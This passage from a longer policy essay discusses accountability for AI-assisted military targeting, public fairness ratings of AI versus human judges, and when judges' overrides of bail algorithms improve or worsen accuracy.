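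Khachatryan writes in *Military AI Challenges Human Accountability* that targeting algorithms have cut the time from data to decision from days to minutes, and sometimes seconds. Some of this saving is harmless, such as the time an analyst no longer spends looking for a file. The harm comes when the army uses the time saved to approve more targets instead of checking each one more carefully.

### The reports from Gaza

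The best-known case is Lavender, a system that Israel reportedly used to mark suspected militants after October 2023. +972 Magazine, an Israeli-Palestinian news site, described it in April 2024, citing unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. One of them, whom Bo quotes, said staff often acted as a "rubber stamp" and spent about 20 seconds on a target, mainly to confirm that it was a man. Another Lieber Institute article, *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026), repeats reports that the system produced tens of thousands of names, that about 10 percent were wrong, and that the rules allowed up to 20 civilian deaths for a low-ranking target.

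Israel's army disputed this account, saying that it used no AI system to identify militants and that Lavender was a database that helped analysts compare intelligence sources. No court has tested either account.

If the officers' account is accurate, the shortage of time was largely a choice. Checking 10,000 names takes about 56 hours of work at 20 seconds each, and about 1,700 hours at ten minutes each, which ten people could do in about a month. An army with thousands of intelligence staff could have spent that time on any target that was not about to move. The magazine also reports that officers learned the error rate from a sample before they adopted the list widely. In a trial for recklessness, that would help show they knew the risk.

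The reported ceiling of 20 civilian deaths shows that the person who approves a strike may have little left to judge. The law requires someone to weigh the expected civilian harm against the military advantage of the particular attack. People, not software, do much of that weighing in advance when they set a fixed allowance for each rank of target. An inquiry should therefore question whoever set the allowance before it questions the officer who approved strikes under it.

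Evidence from 2026 is thinner. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, citing Reuters, reported in November that weapons with autonomous functions had raised concerns in Ukraine, Sudan and the Middle East. Public information often does not establish how large a part a person played in a given attack, as Anews notes, so usually only the armed force itself could prove its claim that its commanders decide.

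### Comparing machines with real soldiers

Heller, a law professor at the University of Copenhagen, thinks that critics of autonomous weapons compare them with an imaginary soldier who sees accurately, reasons clearly and never acts from fear or anger, whereas real soldiers are tired, frightened and biased. He cites one estimate that misidentification caused 70 percent of civilian deaths in Afghanistan and Iraq, and another that it caused 50 percent of those in Afghanistan. If either is roughly right, a weapon that recognised targets better could save many lives.

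He applies the same comparison to accountability. Harm for which nobody is guilty counts against autonomous weapons only if they would cause it more often than soldiers do, and soldiers who make honest mistakes are not guilty either. On this view, Sparrow's demand that someone answer for every death would rule out much ordinary warfare. Heller also thinks command responsibility covers most cases in which investigators cannot find the culprit. In the *Orić* case, the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held that a prosecutor need not name the soldiers who committed a crime if she can show they belonged to a group under the commander's control. The same could apply to a team of unidentified programmers and their boss.

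Bo, a researcher at the Asser Institute in The Hague, objects to judging humans against machines, because most armies are combining the two and the errors that matter arise from the combination. For example, a programmer leaves a group of people out of the training data, the system marks one of them as a fighter, and an analyst in a hurry agrees. It makes little sense to ask whether that was a human error or a machine error. Bo also doubts that anyone can make Heller's comparison properly, because armies publish little about how often their people choose the wrong target.

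Bo does not accept the existing lack of accountability as a standard. Armies may call a failure a "mistake" when better procedures would have prevented it, and AI gives everyone involved one more thing to blame. People kept blaming pilots for accidents even as automated systems took over more of the flying, and Bo fears that courts will treat the operators of AI systems the same way. She expects prosecutors to rely less on intent to kill civilians and more on whether someone ignored a foreseeable risk or failed to supervise. When she wrote, nobody had prosecuted a war crime committed with an AI targeting system.

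Heller (2025), in *The Fetishization of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, concedes that human-machine teams need study but insists that the question is empirical. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, does harm only when the output is wrong. When the output is right, the danger is that an operator will overrule it for no good reason. Heller wants people in the loop only if the weapon is not trustworthy. He expects machines to outperform soldiers first in the air and at sea, and perhaps never in close fighting in cities. He says the state that wants to use the weapon bears the burden of proof.

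This is a reasonable standard, but someone needs to check the proof. A defence ministry that tests its own weapon in secret and announces that the weapon outperforms human soldiers has not answered to any forum in Bovens's sense. The comparison also leaves out the number of attacks. Suppose analysts working alone nominate 100 targets a month and get 20 wrong, but with an AI system they nominate 1,000 and get 100 wrong. The number of people wrongly nominated each month is then five times higher, even though the error rate has halved.

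Schwarz and Renic (2025), in *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason*, object instead that a machine has no conception of the value of a life or the horror of a violent death, and they think this matters when it kills. Heller replies that they never explain why having that conception would make war less violent. His reply is fair if the aim is only to reduce deaths. But a lower death count will not persuade someone who thinks a victim is wronged when the killer does not understand what death is, and no experiment could settle that disagreement.

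A third position denies that there is any gap. Kraska (2021), in *Command Accountability for AI Weapon Systems in the Law of Armed Conflict*, a study from the US Naval War College, argues that the commander is always directly and individually accountable for every weapon his forces use. His superiors can relieve him, end his career or court-martial him. This kind of accountability does not require proof of a war crime. It covers much of what criminal law does not, since an army can dismiss a careless officer whom no court could convict. But it depends on superiors being willing to investigate, and they have little reason to investigate a commander for keeping to the pace of approvals and the civilian casualty ceiling if they set both themselves.

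Others accept that the law still applies but worry that violations will be hard to prove. The Oxford Political Review's *Who Is to Blame for the Doings of the Death Machine?* (2026) argues that victims cannot obtain a remedy if nobody can tell them who decided or how. Heller, by contrast, expects deliberate crimes to be traceable, because an order or a line of code leaves a trace in the machine. A log of every recommendation and how long an officer spent considering it would be better evidence than soldiers' memories, but it would help victims only if someone outside the army could read it.

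### Meaningful human control

States and campaigners who want a new treaty often ask for "meaningful human control" over weapons. The phrase rules out a person who presses a button without knowing why, but it leaves the other requirements undefined. The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed two conditions for such control in 2018.

The first condition, which they call tracking, is that the system responds to the relevant human reasons. One can test this by changing a fact that should matter. If a man on a target list leaves the militia, his name should come off the list. If an enemy soldier drops his rifle and raises his hands, the weapon should not fire. A system that does not respond to such changes fails the condition even if it works exactly as designed.

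The second condition, tracing, requires that the system's acts lead back to at least one designer or user who understands what the system can do and recognises her own moral responsibility for its effects. A general who deploys a weapon he does not understand fails to meet this condition, even if he is willing to take the blame. This is the weakness in Champagne and Tonkens's proposal that a senior figure accept responsibility in advance.

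Neither condition requires a person to approve every attack, and human approval doesn't guarantee that either is met. Counting approvals is therefore a poor way to measure control. A ship's gun that fires automatically at incoming missiles, far from any civilian traffic, could meet both conditions if the officer who switches it on knows its limits. But a person approving names on a target list at three a minute could fail to meet either one.

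Heller would drop the idea of control during an attack. He agrees with the engineer M. L. Cummings that people should certify a weapon beforehand, when they have time to test it and are not under fire. Certification is clearly better than a rushed approval. But as Bo's doubts about testing suggest, an accuracy rate holds only for conditions like those in the test. An enemy who learns what the weapon looks for will change his behaviour, and then someone has to notice that the certified accuracy rate no longer holds.

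### National policy and the UN talks

American policy rests on Directive 3000.09, which the Department of Defense issued in 2012 and last updated in 2023, according to the Lieber Institute's account of May 2026. It requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It also requires realistic testing and legal review, but it does not require a person to approve each attack. The United States defends this flexibility by arguing that a defence against incoming drones may need less human input at the moment of firing than a munition that searches for targets in a city. That is true, but an inquiry would have difficulty judging an officer's conduct by a standard as vague as "appropriate".

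This policy was part of a dispute in early 2026 between the Pentagon and Anthropic. Anthropic wanted its contract to restrict the use of its models in fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, while the Pentagon insisted on "any lawful use". OpenAI then reached an agreement that referred to existing policy requirements for human control. No law sets a fixed level of human control over weapons, so "any lawful use" leaves the level to the department, which can rewrite its own directive. Changing a contract restriction would have required Anthropic's consent. But Anthropic is an unelected company, and it is odd for a supplier's terms to restrain an army more than the legislature does.

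States agree more readily about nuclear weapons. In 2022 the United States committed itself to keeping a human in the loop for all actions critical to informing and carrying out the president's decisions on nuclear use. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The American commitment is broader because it also covers the information that reaches the president. The joint statement would allow an AI to issue warnings of an attack, including a false one like the warning Petrov doubted in 1983, provided that a person decided how to respond.

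Countries are discussing a general rule under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 member states that already restricts mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. At the 2 to 6 March 2026 session, more than 70 states supported a binding standard of human control. The American delegation rejected the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care". It argued that existing law requires human judgment where it matters and that fixed standards would handicap forces whose enemies ignore them.

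The treaty's Review Conference ended in Geneva on 21 November without a mandate to negotiate binding rules. Nearly 100 states wanted such rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026). The convention works by consensus, so one objection is enough to block a decision. A proposal from Brazil, Austria and five other countries to start formal treaty negotiations failed. The members instead agreed that experts would develop an instrument over two years and recommend whether it should be binding. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and said a binding treaty was still possible. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity.

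Until at least 2028, this convention will probably contain no rule that a person must approve an attack. Under the existing law of war, attackers must still distinguish fighters from civilians, avoid excessive civilian harm and take feasible precautions, whatever weapon they use.

### Speed and the power to refuse

People who want soldiers and commanders to keep the decision to use force often point out that a person can refuse an unlawful order. The Rome Statute gives soldiers a reason to refuse. Under article 33, a soldier who commits a war crime on orders is guilty unless all three of these conditions hold: he was legally bound to obey, he did not know that the order was unlawful, and the order was not manifestly unlawful.

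Heller doubts that soldiers' refusal to obey orders protects many civilians. Soldiers can disobey orders to kill civilians, but they seem far more likely to comply, given how often armies and militias massacre civilians. He thinks engineers could program an autonomous weapon never to attack anyone it identifies as a civilian, so that it would reject such orders more reliably than a soldier would. One design he cites would require special permission from two people to change the weapon's built-in legal limits.

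That design reveals a problem with his comparison of one soldier with one weapon. A large massacre by soldiers needs hundreds of people to take part or look away, and any of them may refuse, warn the victims or testify later. If obedient machines do the killing, only the two people who hold the keys have to agree. A government bent on a crime will find two willing people more easily than several hundred. Even if most soldiers comply, the outside world often learns of the crime from the few who do not. This argument supports keeping people at several points in the chain of command, but it gives little support to having one officer approve what the machines propose.

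Mercy towards enemy fighters is a weaker reason for keeping people in charge. At Anzio in the Second World War, some British soldiers saw a German soldier enjoying the spring day in plain view and scared him off, although the law permitted them to kill him. Their sergeant was displeased because the man could now tell his friends where their trenches were. Shany (2025), in *Programmed to Obey*, raises the concern that machines which comply strictly with the law may conflict with its humanitarian spirit, and mercy like that shown at Anzio could be lost. But a bomber crew at 25,000 feet can't see what a man on the ground is doing, so the loss is confined to a shrinking part of modern war.

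The argument from speed is strong where delay would kill people and the target is plainly a weapon. A crew under missile attack may have only seconds, and requiring an officer to approve each shot could kill everyone on board without protecting any civilian. An armed force can reasonably let the defences fire by themselves, with a named officer answerable for switching them on. Speed does not justify skipping an officer's approval for a strike on a man who has been on a target list for a month and is asleep at home. An officer could spend ten more minutes checking with little disadvantage to the attacker, and might find that the man's phone now belongs to his brother.

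## Measuring whether the public would accept an AI decision

Defenders of human judges, executives and commanders often say that the public would not accept a machine in these roles. Researchers can test this claim more easily than claims about moral responsibility, and they have tested it mostly for courts and public agencies. Their experiments support the claim when an AI decides alone. But a human decision-maker who barely looks at the case seems to reassure the public about as well as one who studies it, so public trust is a questionable reason for keeping people in these roles.

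### The same case with a different judge

Most of the experiments use vignettes, short descriptions of an imaginary case. The researchers write several versions that differ in a detail, such as who makes the decision, and give each participant one at random. Participants then rate how fair the procedure was, usually on a scale from 1 to 7. Because assignment is random, a large difference between the average ratings probably comes from the changed detail rather than from differences between the participants.

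Chen and colleagues ran their first experiment in September 2020 with 1,710 Americans. They wrote three stories in which a 25-year-old called John Smith loses. In one, an arbitrator refuses him a refund for a $2,500 camera that he says has a smudge on the lens. In another, a court denies him bail after police find four pounds of marijuana in his car. In the third, he waves a gun during a bank robbery, the teller dies of a heart attack, and he gets 15 years, the maximum sentence for manslaughter.

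Either a person or an algorithm made the decision, with or without a hearing. At a hearing before the algorithm, John spoke to a computer that transcribed his words. The reasoning was either too complex to describe simply or followed a flowchart that let anyone see how much each factor mattered. The researchers presented both decision-makers as highly competent. In the bail story, for example, both the judge and the algorithm could predict very accurately whether John would flee or commit another crime.

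Participants rated the algorithm's procedure 0.47 points lower on average. When the experiment was repeated in March 2021 with 5,086 people and only the bail story, the human-AI fairness gap was 0.58 points, or about a third of a standard deviation (a measure of how much ratings typically differ from one another). Whether the judge was human and whether there was a hearing explained only about 3 percent of the variation in ratings.

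The table gives the average fairness ratings in the first experiment.

| Who decided | Camera refund | Bail | Sentencing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 3.59 | 4.63 | 4.97 |
| Algorithm | 3.24 | 4.22 | 4.42 |

The gap in fairness ratings looks wider where the stakes are higher, but the experiment was too small to rule out chance. The kind of case mattered more than who decided it. Participants rated an algorithm that sent John to prison for 15 years as fairer than a human arbitrator who refused him a refund, perhaps because the retailer's terms had forced him into arbitration. Companies still use such terms, so a rating half a point lower is not enough by itself to reject a procedure. Neither experiment measured whether a lower rating makes people less willing to obey the law.

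### What narrows the gap

In the second experiment, a hearing raised the fairness rating by 0.29 points and an understandable decision raised it by 0.30. Together, these increases almost exactly equal the gap between human and AI judges, so participants rated an AI judge that offered both about as fair as a human judge who offered neither. A hearing alone closed less than half of the gap.

Chen and colleagues call this "algorithmic offsetting". It works by comparing an AI court that offers more procedure with a human court that offers less. The two improvements helped human judges at least as much as they helped the AI, so the gap would remain if both courts offered the same procedure. Offsetting is more realistic where human hearings cost too much to provide, as in small claims that a judge decides from documents alone.

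To learn why people thought the AI less fair, the researchers also asked how often the decision-maker was right, whether it considered all the relevant facts, whether it understood John's perspective, and whether John felt he had a good opportunity to make his arguments. They then estimated how much of the gap each belief explained:

- accuracy, 29 percent
- thoroughness, 27 percent
- understanding John's perspective, 12 percent
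- having a voice, 2 percent

These shares assume that no hidden attitude affects both the beliefs and the fairness rating, which the data cannot confirm. Someone who dislikes computers may give the AI low marks on every question, and the calculation will then count some of the effect of that dislike as an effect of accuracy. The researchers adjusted for participants' trust in legal authorities, but a person can trust courts and still dislike computers. The small share for voice is still surprising, since many lawyers would expect a machine to be worst at making people feel heard.

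Giving reasons also narrows the gap. Henning and Langenbach (2024), in *Bridging the Human-Automation Fairness Gap*, showed 4,250 people in Germany letters from public authorities about a refugee's request to move, a daycare place and a university application. Some letters carried an official's signature, and others stated that the decision was fully automated. The letters gave either no reason, a reference to "the applicable regulations", the general rule, or one of two explanations of the individual case. In the daycare example, a mother learned either that the centres she chose were full, or that she might have got a place if she had considered centres further away.

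People rated automated decisions about half a point less fair than human ones when the individual case wasn't explained, and around 0.2 points less fair when it was. An automated letter that explained the case scored about 0.6 points higher than an official's letter that gave no reasons. This suggests that an agency would gain more public approval by explaining its decisions than by having a person sign them. The effect of explaining varied, however, and in the daycare case a gap of 0.26 to 0.36 points remained.

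The empty reference to the regulations also raised ratings, by 0.39 points for officials' decisions and 0.30 for automated ones. Any lawful decision follows the applicable regulations, so people learned nothing about their case from this sentence. When an official decided on the university application, the reference raised ratings as much as a real explanation did. Henning and Langenbach wrote the letters themselves and did not test a working AI system. Readers would probably find an equally specific letter from a language model just as fair, even if its explanation was untrue.

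### Adding a person with the final say

Few institutions plan to let AI decide alone, so people's reactions to AI that advises a human matter more. *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap* (Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments on this with 7,651 participants. The cases again involved sentencing, bail and arbitration. The decision-maker was a human, an algorithm, or a human who reviewed the algorithm's recommendation and kept final authority.

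The gap disappeared when a human had the final say, even if she barely scrutinized the recommendation. An earlier draft of the study, described in a seminar notice from the Amsterdam Center for Law and Economics (ACLE, 2025), had over 4,800 observations and varied whether the judge's review was thorough or brief. In that draft, a brief review closed the gap completely.

The effect of human review varied between groups. It closed the gap completely for White participants and for conservatives, but only partly for Black liberals. Black liberals may doubt that a judge will correct a biased recommendation, though this is a guess. Whatever the reason, a court with many Black defendants cannot assume that they will find human review as reassuring as the average American does.

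Demir, Rose and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Human, and Hybrid Judges*, found a similar pattern with 264 participants. The participants rated AI judges as significantly less fair, both in their procedure and in how they treated people, but rated a human working with AI about the same as a human alone. If the three groups were of equal size, each had only 88 people, and a study that small could easily miss a difference as large as the one Chen and colleagues found in 2021. The study therefore adds some support to the finding that people see an AI deciding alone as less fair, but little to the finding that human review removes that difference.

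These results give a legislature a reason to keep final authority with a person, but almost as good a reason to keep only the appearance of that authority. A court could buy a faulty system, pay a judge to glance at each recommendation, and win the same public approval as a court whose judges study every file. The 2026 study calls this danger human-washing, the use of nominal human review to make an automated decision look legitimate.

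The public is badly placed to prevent human-washing, because people's fairness ratings hardly depend on how carefully the human reviews the case. If the same is true of military decisions, the Israeli officers who reportedly spent 20 seconds on each name would reassure people about as much as officers who spent an hour. An institution therefore cannot treat public approval as evidence that its review is real and has to check the quality of the review in other ways.

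### When people prefer the machine

In vignette studies people judge somebody else's case, but in *Ruled by robots* (Chugunova and Luhan, 2024) participants had their own money to lose. They first earned tokens through a coin toss, a counting task and a puzzle from an intelligence test, so their earnings depended on luck, effort and talent. The researchers then paired them and let each choose whether a person or an algorithm would redistribute the pair's earnings. The person was an anonymous stranger with nothing to gain, and the algorithm had been trained on decisions people made in an earlier study.

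More than 64 percent chose the algorithm. Chugunova and Luhan expected people to choose it mainly to avoid bias, so in some versions the human could see which painting each participant had picked and might favour one of them for it. This made no clear difference to how many chose the algorithm. Yet participants were slightly more satisfied with the human's decisions, whatever those decisions were. They reacted worst when a division followed no recognisable principle of fairness (equal shares or reward for effort, for example).

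The same people therefore preferred one decision-maker but rated the other slightly better. A lower fairness rating for AI judges thus does not prove that litigants would avoid them if given a choice. However, the sums were small, and the human was an unknown amateur rather than a trained judge who must give reasons. Choices in real disputes are also hard to interpret, since a party that gains from delay may refuse an AI arbitrator for that reason alone.

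Some people may turn to AI because they distrust the humans available. Galindez-Acosta and Giraldo-Huertas (2025), in *Trust in AI emerges from distrust in humans*, asked 55 Colombian students whom they would consult in 30 situations, ranging from wondering when the light bulb was invented to wanting revenge. The students chose an adult 35 percent of the time, an AI chatbot 28 percent of the time, and a priest, peer or voice assistant the rest of the time. They preferred AI for factual questions and people for social and moral ones. Students who trusted priests, peers and adults less were more likely to choose AI.

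The participants were a small group of psychology and nursing students, and asking for advice is different from being judged. Still, the idea would explain the results of an older poll about courts. In The Harris Poll's *Americans' Verdict* (2023), eight in ten Americans said the court system was biased, and more than four in ten thought an AI judge would be more likely to give a fair sentence. If distrust of judges makes AI attractive, a court could regain support by treating people better, without changing its technology.

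### Polls about judges, managers and weapons

Newer polls find much less support for letting AI decide alone. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* reports a July 2026 survey of 5,154 adults. Fewer than one in ten would let AI make the final decision without human supervision on parole, hiring, loans, college admission or priority for a medical procedure. Between 45 and 54 percent wanted no AI at all in those decisions. Only 26 percent would let it assist with parole.

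The contrast with 2023 may be due to the questions more than to a change of mind. Someone can believe that an AI would sentence more fairly than a biased judge and still not want it to act unsupervised. In a Johns Hopkins survey of 2,122 adults, over 73 percent wanted a legal right to deal with a real person in places such as courts, hospitals and benefits offices (The Independent, *Hate talking to AI customer support?*, 2026). Support crossed party lines and included the people who viewed AI most favourably. Such a right could still let an AI make the first decision.

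One poll conflicts with the finding that a human's final authority closes the gap. According to KOTA Radio's *Survey Finds 73 Percent of Californians Unaware Courts Use AI to Help*, 46 percent of respondents thought AI-assisted rulings would be less fair than rulings by a judge and human staff, 13 percent thought they would be fairer and 17 percent saw no difference. These figures should be treated with caution because they come from a press release. But the conflict may be real, because the poll asked people to compare two kinds of ruling directly, while in most vignette experiments each participant reads about only one kind of decision-maker. A defendant who learns that judges in a neighbouring county work without AI can make the same comparison as the poll's respondents.

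Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 80 percent of Americans would not take a job in which an AI program supervised them and assigned their tasks and schedules, while 15 percent would. This matters to a board that wants to hire staff, but it doesn't measure whether shareholders would accept an AI chief executive. Shareholders might be happy with one that employees hated. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* found that Americans have become less likely to trust businesses to use AI responsibly, which reflects their view of businesses as much as their view of AI.

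Quinnipiac University also found that 51 percent opposed the military's use of AI to select targets and 36 percent supported it. Gen Z opposed it by 69 to 24 percent, while the oldest generation supported it by 47 to 32. The question did not specify whether an officer would approve each target, so opponents may have been thinking of either AI that advises officers or autonomous weapons. The American poll also did not measure the views of civilians who live near the targets.

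People also use AI more than they say they trust it. In the Quinnipiac University poll, 51 percent used it for research, up from 37 percent in April 2025, but only 21 percent thought they could trust its information most or almost all of the time, about the same share as a year before. In a Morning Consult poll of May 2026, 58 percent, apparently of daily users, had acted on AI's advice in the past week without checking it elsewhere, according to Washington AI Network's *New Survey on AI of 1,500+ U.S. Adults Finds a Sharp Divide* (2026). Taking advice is voluntary, though, whereas a defendant could not ignore an AI's ruling.

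### Earned and unearned trust

Trust is earned when it depends on evidence that a decision-maker deserves it, so that it rises and falls with performance. Trust in a judge is largely unearned if it stays the same whether the judge reads the file or only glances at it. The extra approval an official gains by mentioning the applicable regulations is largely unearned too.

Distrust can be as badly informed as trust. According to Rutgers, 56 percent of Democrats and 45 percent of Republicans had confidence in AI to act in the public interest in late 2024. By August 2026, the figures were 44 percent for Democrats and 56 percent for Republicans. Both parties were judging the same technology, so its accuracy is unlikely to explain the reversal. Using AI does not seem to make people much better informed either. Among daily users, 82 percent said they understood the basics of how AI works, but daily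 users as a group correctly judged only 49 percent of 12 statements about it, compared with 48 percent for all respondents.

It is questionable how far a court should defer to opinions like these. If an experiment found that people rated women judges half a point less fair than men, few people would conclude that women should not be judges. Excluding AI is easier to defend, because a machine has no claim to the job and is not wronged by being refused it. But defendants are entitled to a good decision, and if an AI would wrongly jail fewer people, rejecting it to keep the public comfortable would mean wrongly jailing some defendants who would otherwise have gone free.

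Public distrust of AI is a practical reason to keep a human judge for now, even if the distrust is mistaken. Courts rely on most people who lose a case to accept the ruling without being forced to, so a court that people despise may fail at its job however accurate it is. Distrust is a weaker reason to keep a human in charge of a small company, because customers can go elsewhere, whereas people cannot avoid a court.

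### Whether trust would follow accuracy

Better evidence of AI's accuracy could narrow the gap, but closing it would probably take a lot of persuasion. Chen and colleagues calculated that if participants had thought the AI and the judge equally accurate, about 0.42 points of the 0.59-point gap would have remained. If they had also thought the two equally thorough, roughly 0.26 points would have remained. To close the gap completely, people might need to believe that the AI was clearly better than the judge.

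Telling people that an AI is very accurate may not be enough to persuade them, because the bail story already did so. A published record of its results might be more convincing. Courts could keep such a record for predictions like whether a released defendant returns for trial, but there is no similar measure of the right sentence for manslaughter. In a poll reported in *Americans See AI’s Promise. They Just Don’t Trust It* (Weimer, 2026), three-quarters of Americans thought AI incapable of making ethical decisions. Someone who holds that view can accept that an AI predicts better than a judge and still object to letting it sentence people.

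Henning and Langenbach note that people often prefer a human even when they have evidence that an algorithm performs at least as well, a tendency psychologists call algorithm aversion. But they also cite studies of traffic control and university admissions in which people preferred automated decisions. The preference seems to depend on the task, so a result about daycare places may not apply to prison sentences.

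Quinnipiac University's question about medicine comes closest to a direct test. The pollsters asked people to suppose that an AI tool had proved more accurate than a human at reading medical scans. 81 percent wanted both an AI and a human to read their scans, 14 percent wanted only a human and 3 percent only an AI. The pollsters interpreted this as a lack of trust in AI, but only the 14 percent clearly preferred the less accurate reader. The pollsters did not say how accurate the two would be together, and a patient could sensibly expect two readers to catch more than one would.

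A better question would have been whether people still wanted the human involved after being told that adding her made the result worse. Those who said yes would value human involvement for its own sake, while those who changed their minds would support human authority only as long as they believed it improved decisions. A legislature that relied on the second group's support would have to expect it to fade.

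### A survey for a real office

Suppose a county is considering letting an AI decide bail for minor charges. A national poll about AI judges would be of little use to it. A good survey would do the following:

1. Question people who have been through the county's bail hearings, as well as victims of crime and other residents. It would include enough people from groups that distrust the courts to report their answers separately.
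2. Describe the arrangements that the county could really offer. If a defendant now waits two days in a cell for a four-minute hearing, the human version should say so, and the AI version should explain how to appeal.
3. Show each person one version first, as the experiments do, and then the others for a direct comparison.
4. Vary the outcome. John Smith lost in every story, and people may care less about who decides when the decision is to release them.
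5. Give measured error rates for each arrangement, and change them in some versions. If fairness ratings follow the error rates, the trust is at least partly earned.
6. State how many minutes the judge spends on the AI's recommendation, and vary the number.
7. Describe a wrongful refusal of bail and ask for the ratings again, since the county will eventually have to defend one.

Given how much ratings varied in the 2021 experiment, the county would need about 150 people per version to reliably detect a gap as large as the one found then, and about 550 per version to detect a gap of 0.3 points. If it cannot afford that many, it should test fewer versions.

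The county could also observe behaviour in low-stakes cases. It might let randomly chosen drivers with parking fines decide whether an AI or a person hears their objection, then count how many choose each, how many appeal and how many pay. Payment is a better sign that people accept a ruling than a rating on a scale, although someone who pays a $40 fine might not accept three weeks in jail as readily.

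A board considering an AI executive should survey shareholders, staff and customers separately, because an average could hide that shareholders approve while staff plan to leave. A defence ministry has a harder task because it can rarely survey the civilians who bear the risk of a mistaken attack. It can survey its own citizens and soldiers, and the question should state whether an officer approves each target and how long the officer has to decide. But domestic approval can't show that the people most affected would accept the decision.

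## Estimating what the human adds or costs in accuracy

A county has to measure how often each arrangement goes wrong before it can tell its residents. The error rates also matter to the argument from accountability. If judges decide worse than the AI that advises them, keeping them in charge does harm, mostly to defendants and victims of crime. A legislature may accept that harm in order to have a person who can answer for the decision, but it should know roughly how great the harm is.

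### When overrides help

Someone who always follows the AI makes exactly the AI's errors, so a human can change the number of errors only by overriding the AI. Suppose an AI advises on 1,000 yes-or-no cases and is wrong in 60. Each override either corrects one of those 60 errors or creates a new one.

| | No overrides | 100 overrides, 20 right | 30 overrides, 25 right |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI errors corrected | 0 | 20 | 25 |
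| New errors | 0 | 80 | 5 |
| Total errors | 60 | 120 | 40 |

If she overrides *n* recommendations and is right in *r* of them, the total number of errors is 60 − *r* + (*n* − *r*). That is less than 60 only if *r* is more than half of *n*. When both kinds of error are equally serious, overriding therefore helps only if more than half of the overrides are right.

The fewer mistakes the AI makes, the harder this rule is to satisfy, even though the AI's error rate does not appear in it. If she picked cases to override at random, she would be right in 6 percent of them. The AI's correct recommendations outnumber its mistakes by about 16 to 1, so whatever makes her suspicious must be more than about 16 times as common among the mistakes as among the correct recommendations. If the AI were wrong in only 10 cases, that figure would rise to 99. A false record of a missed hearing could be evidence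 that strong, but a bad feeling about the defendant's manner probably isn't.

The rule changes when one kind of mistake is worse than the other. Let *J* be the harm of jailing someone who would have behaved well, and *R* the harm of releasing someone who goes on to miss court or commit a crime. A judge who releases a defendant against the AI's advice prevents *J* if she is right and causes *R* if she is wrong. If *p* is the share of such overrides that are right, they help on balance when *pJ* > (1 − *p*)*R*, or *p* > *R*/(*J* + *R*). For jailing against advice, the threshold is *J*/(*J* + *R*). If a wrongful release is three times as bad as a wrongful jailing, more than 75 percent of her releases against advice must be right for them to help, compared with more than 25 percent of her jailings against advice.

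A judge who often overrides the AI may be predicting badly, or she may weigh false positives and false negatives differently from whoever set the AI's threshold. We cannot tell which from a simple count of errors.

### The outcomes nobody sees

Bail is the best-studied case because the prediction is concrete and courts make it often. But researchers can't observe what jailed defendants would have done if released. They also can't reliably infer it from the defendants who were released, because judges presumably release the people who seem safest, sometimes for reasons that aren't recorded in the file.

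Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, trained an algorithm on New York City bail cases. They had no data on what jailed defendants would have done if released. To deal with this, they relied partly on the near-random assignment of cases, which gave strict and lenient judges similar defendants. They could start with the people lenient judges had released, let the algorithm choose which of them to jail until it matched a stricter judge's jailing rate, and compare the remaining crime with that under the stricter judge.

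*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* reports a policy simulation in which an algorithm cut crime by up to 24.7 percent with no change in the jailing rate, or cut jailing by up to 41.9 percent with no increase in crime. Every category of crime fell, including violent crime, and the algorithm could reduce racial disparities at the same time. An earlier working-paper version suggests that judges did worse because they seemed to respond to noise as if it were useful information.

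These are large gains, but no court has tested them by letting the model decide. The simulation releases some people whom judges jailed, so it must estimate their behaviour from that of similar people whom judges released. If a judge jailed a man because he threatened a witness in court, and the threat is not in the data, the estimate will be too optimistic. The model also had a narrow task. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, the Bureau of Justice Assistance's digest of the study, explains that the model predicted failure to appear, the only legal basis for these decisions in the city's non-felony cases, and did not consider whether to set bail or how much.

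The judges' own way of weighing the two errors probably does not, by itself, explain how all of them decide. The economist Ashesh Rambachan used 758,027 pretrial decisions in New York City to test something close to the defence that judges have different values rather than poor predictions. According to Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions*, he found that at least 32 percent of judges made decisions inconsistent with expected utility maximisation, the standard economic model in which a person weighs each outcome by how likely it is and how bad it would be.

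### Judges who overrule a risk score

The New York study compared an algorithm with judges working without it. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studied judges who received an algorithm's advice and could reject it, which is closer to what most courts want. The study covered 37,855 cases decided by 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic city between October 2016 and March 2020. The algorithm scored each defendant from 1 to 6 for the risk of missing court and for the risk of a new arrest, then recommended release or detention. Judges overrode it in 18 percent of cases. They jailed 12 percent of the defendants it recommended releasing and released 54 percent of those it recommended jailing.

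To separate skill from leniency, the researchers compared each judge with the algorithm at her own release rate. If a judge released 85 percent of defendants, they asked how many would have missed court or been arrested had the algorithm released the 85 percent it rated safest. Under this comparison, a judge does worse than the algorithm only if she releases the wrong people, not if she is merely more lenient than its designers.

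This comparison includes people whom the algorithm would have released but the judge jailed, so nobody could observe how they would have behaved if released. To estimate this, the researchers plotted each judge's release rate against the misconduct rate of the people she released, and extended the line to a release rate of 100 percent. Because the court assigned judges more or less at random, the misconduct rate at that point estimates what would have happened if everyone had been released. They repeated this for groups of defendants below different risk-score cutoffs. The result depends heavily on this method. When the researchers made only best-case and worst-case assumptions about jailed defendants, the share of judges doing worse than the algorithm could have been anything from 0 to 98 percent.

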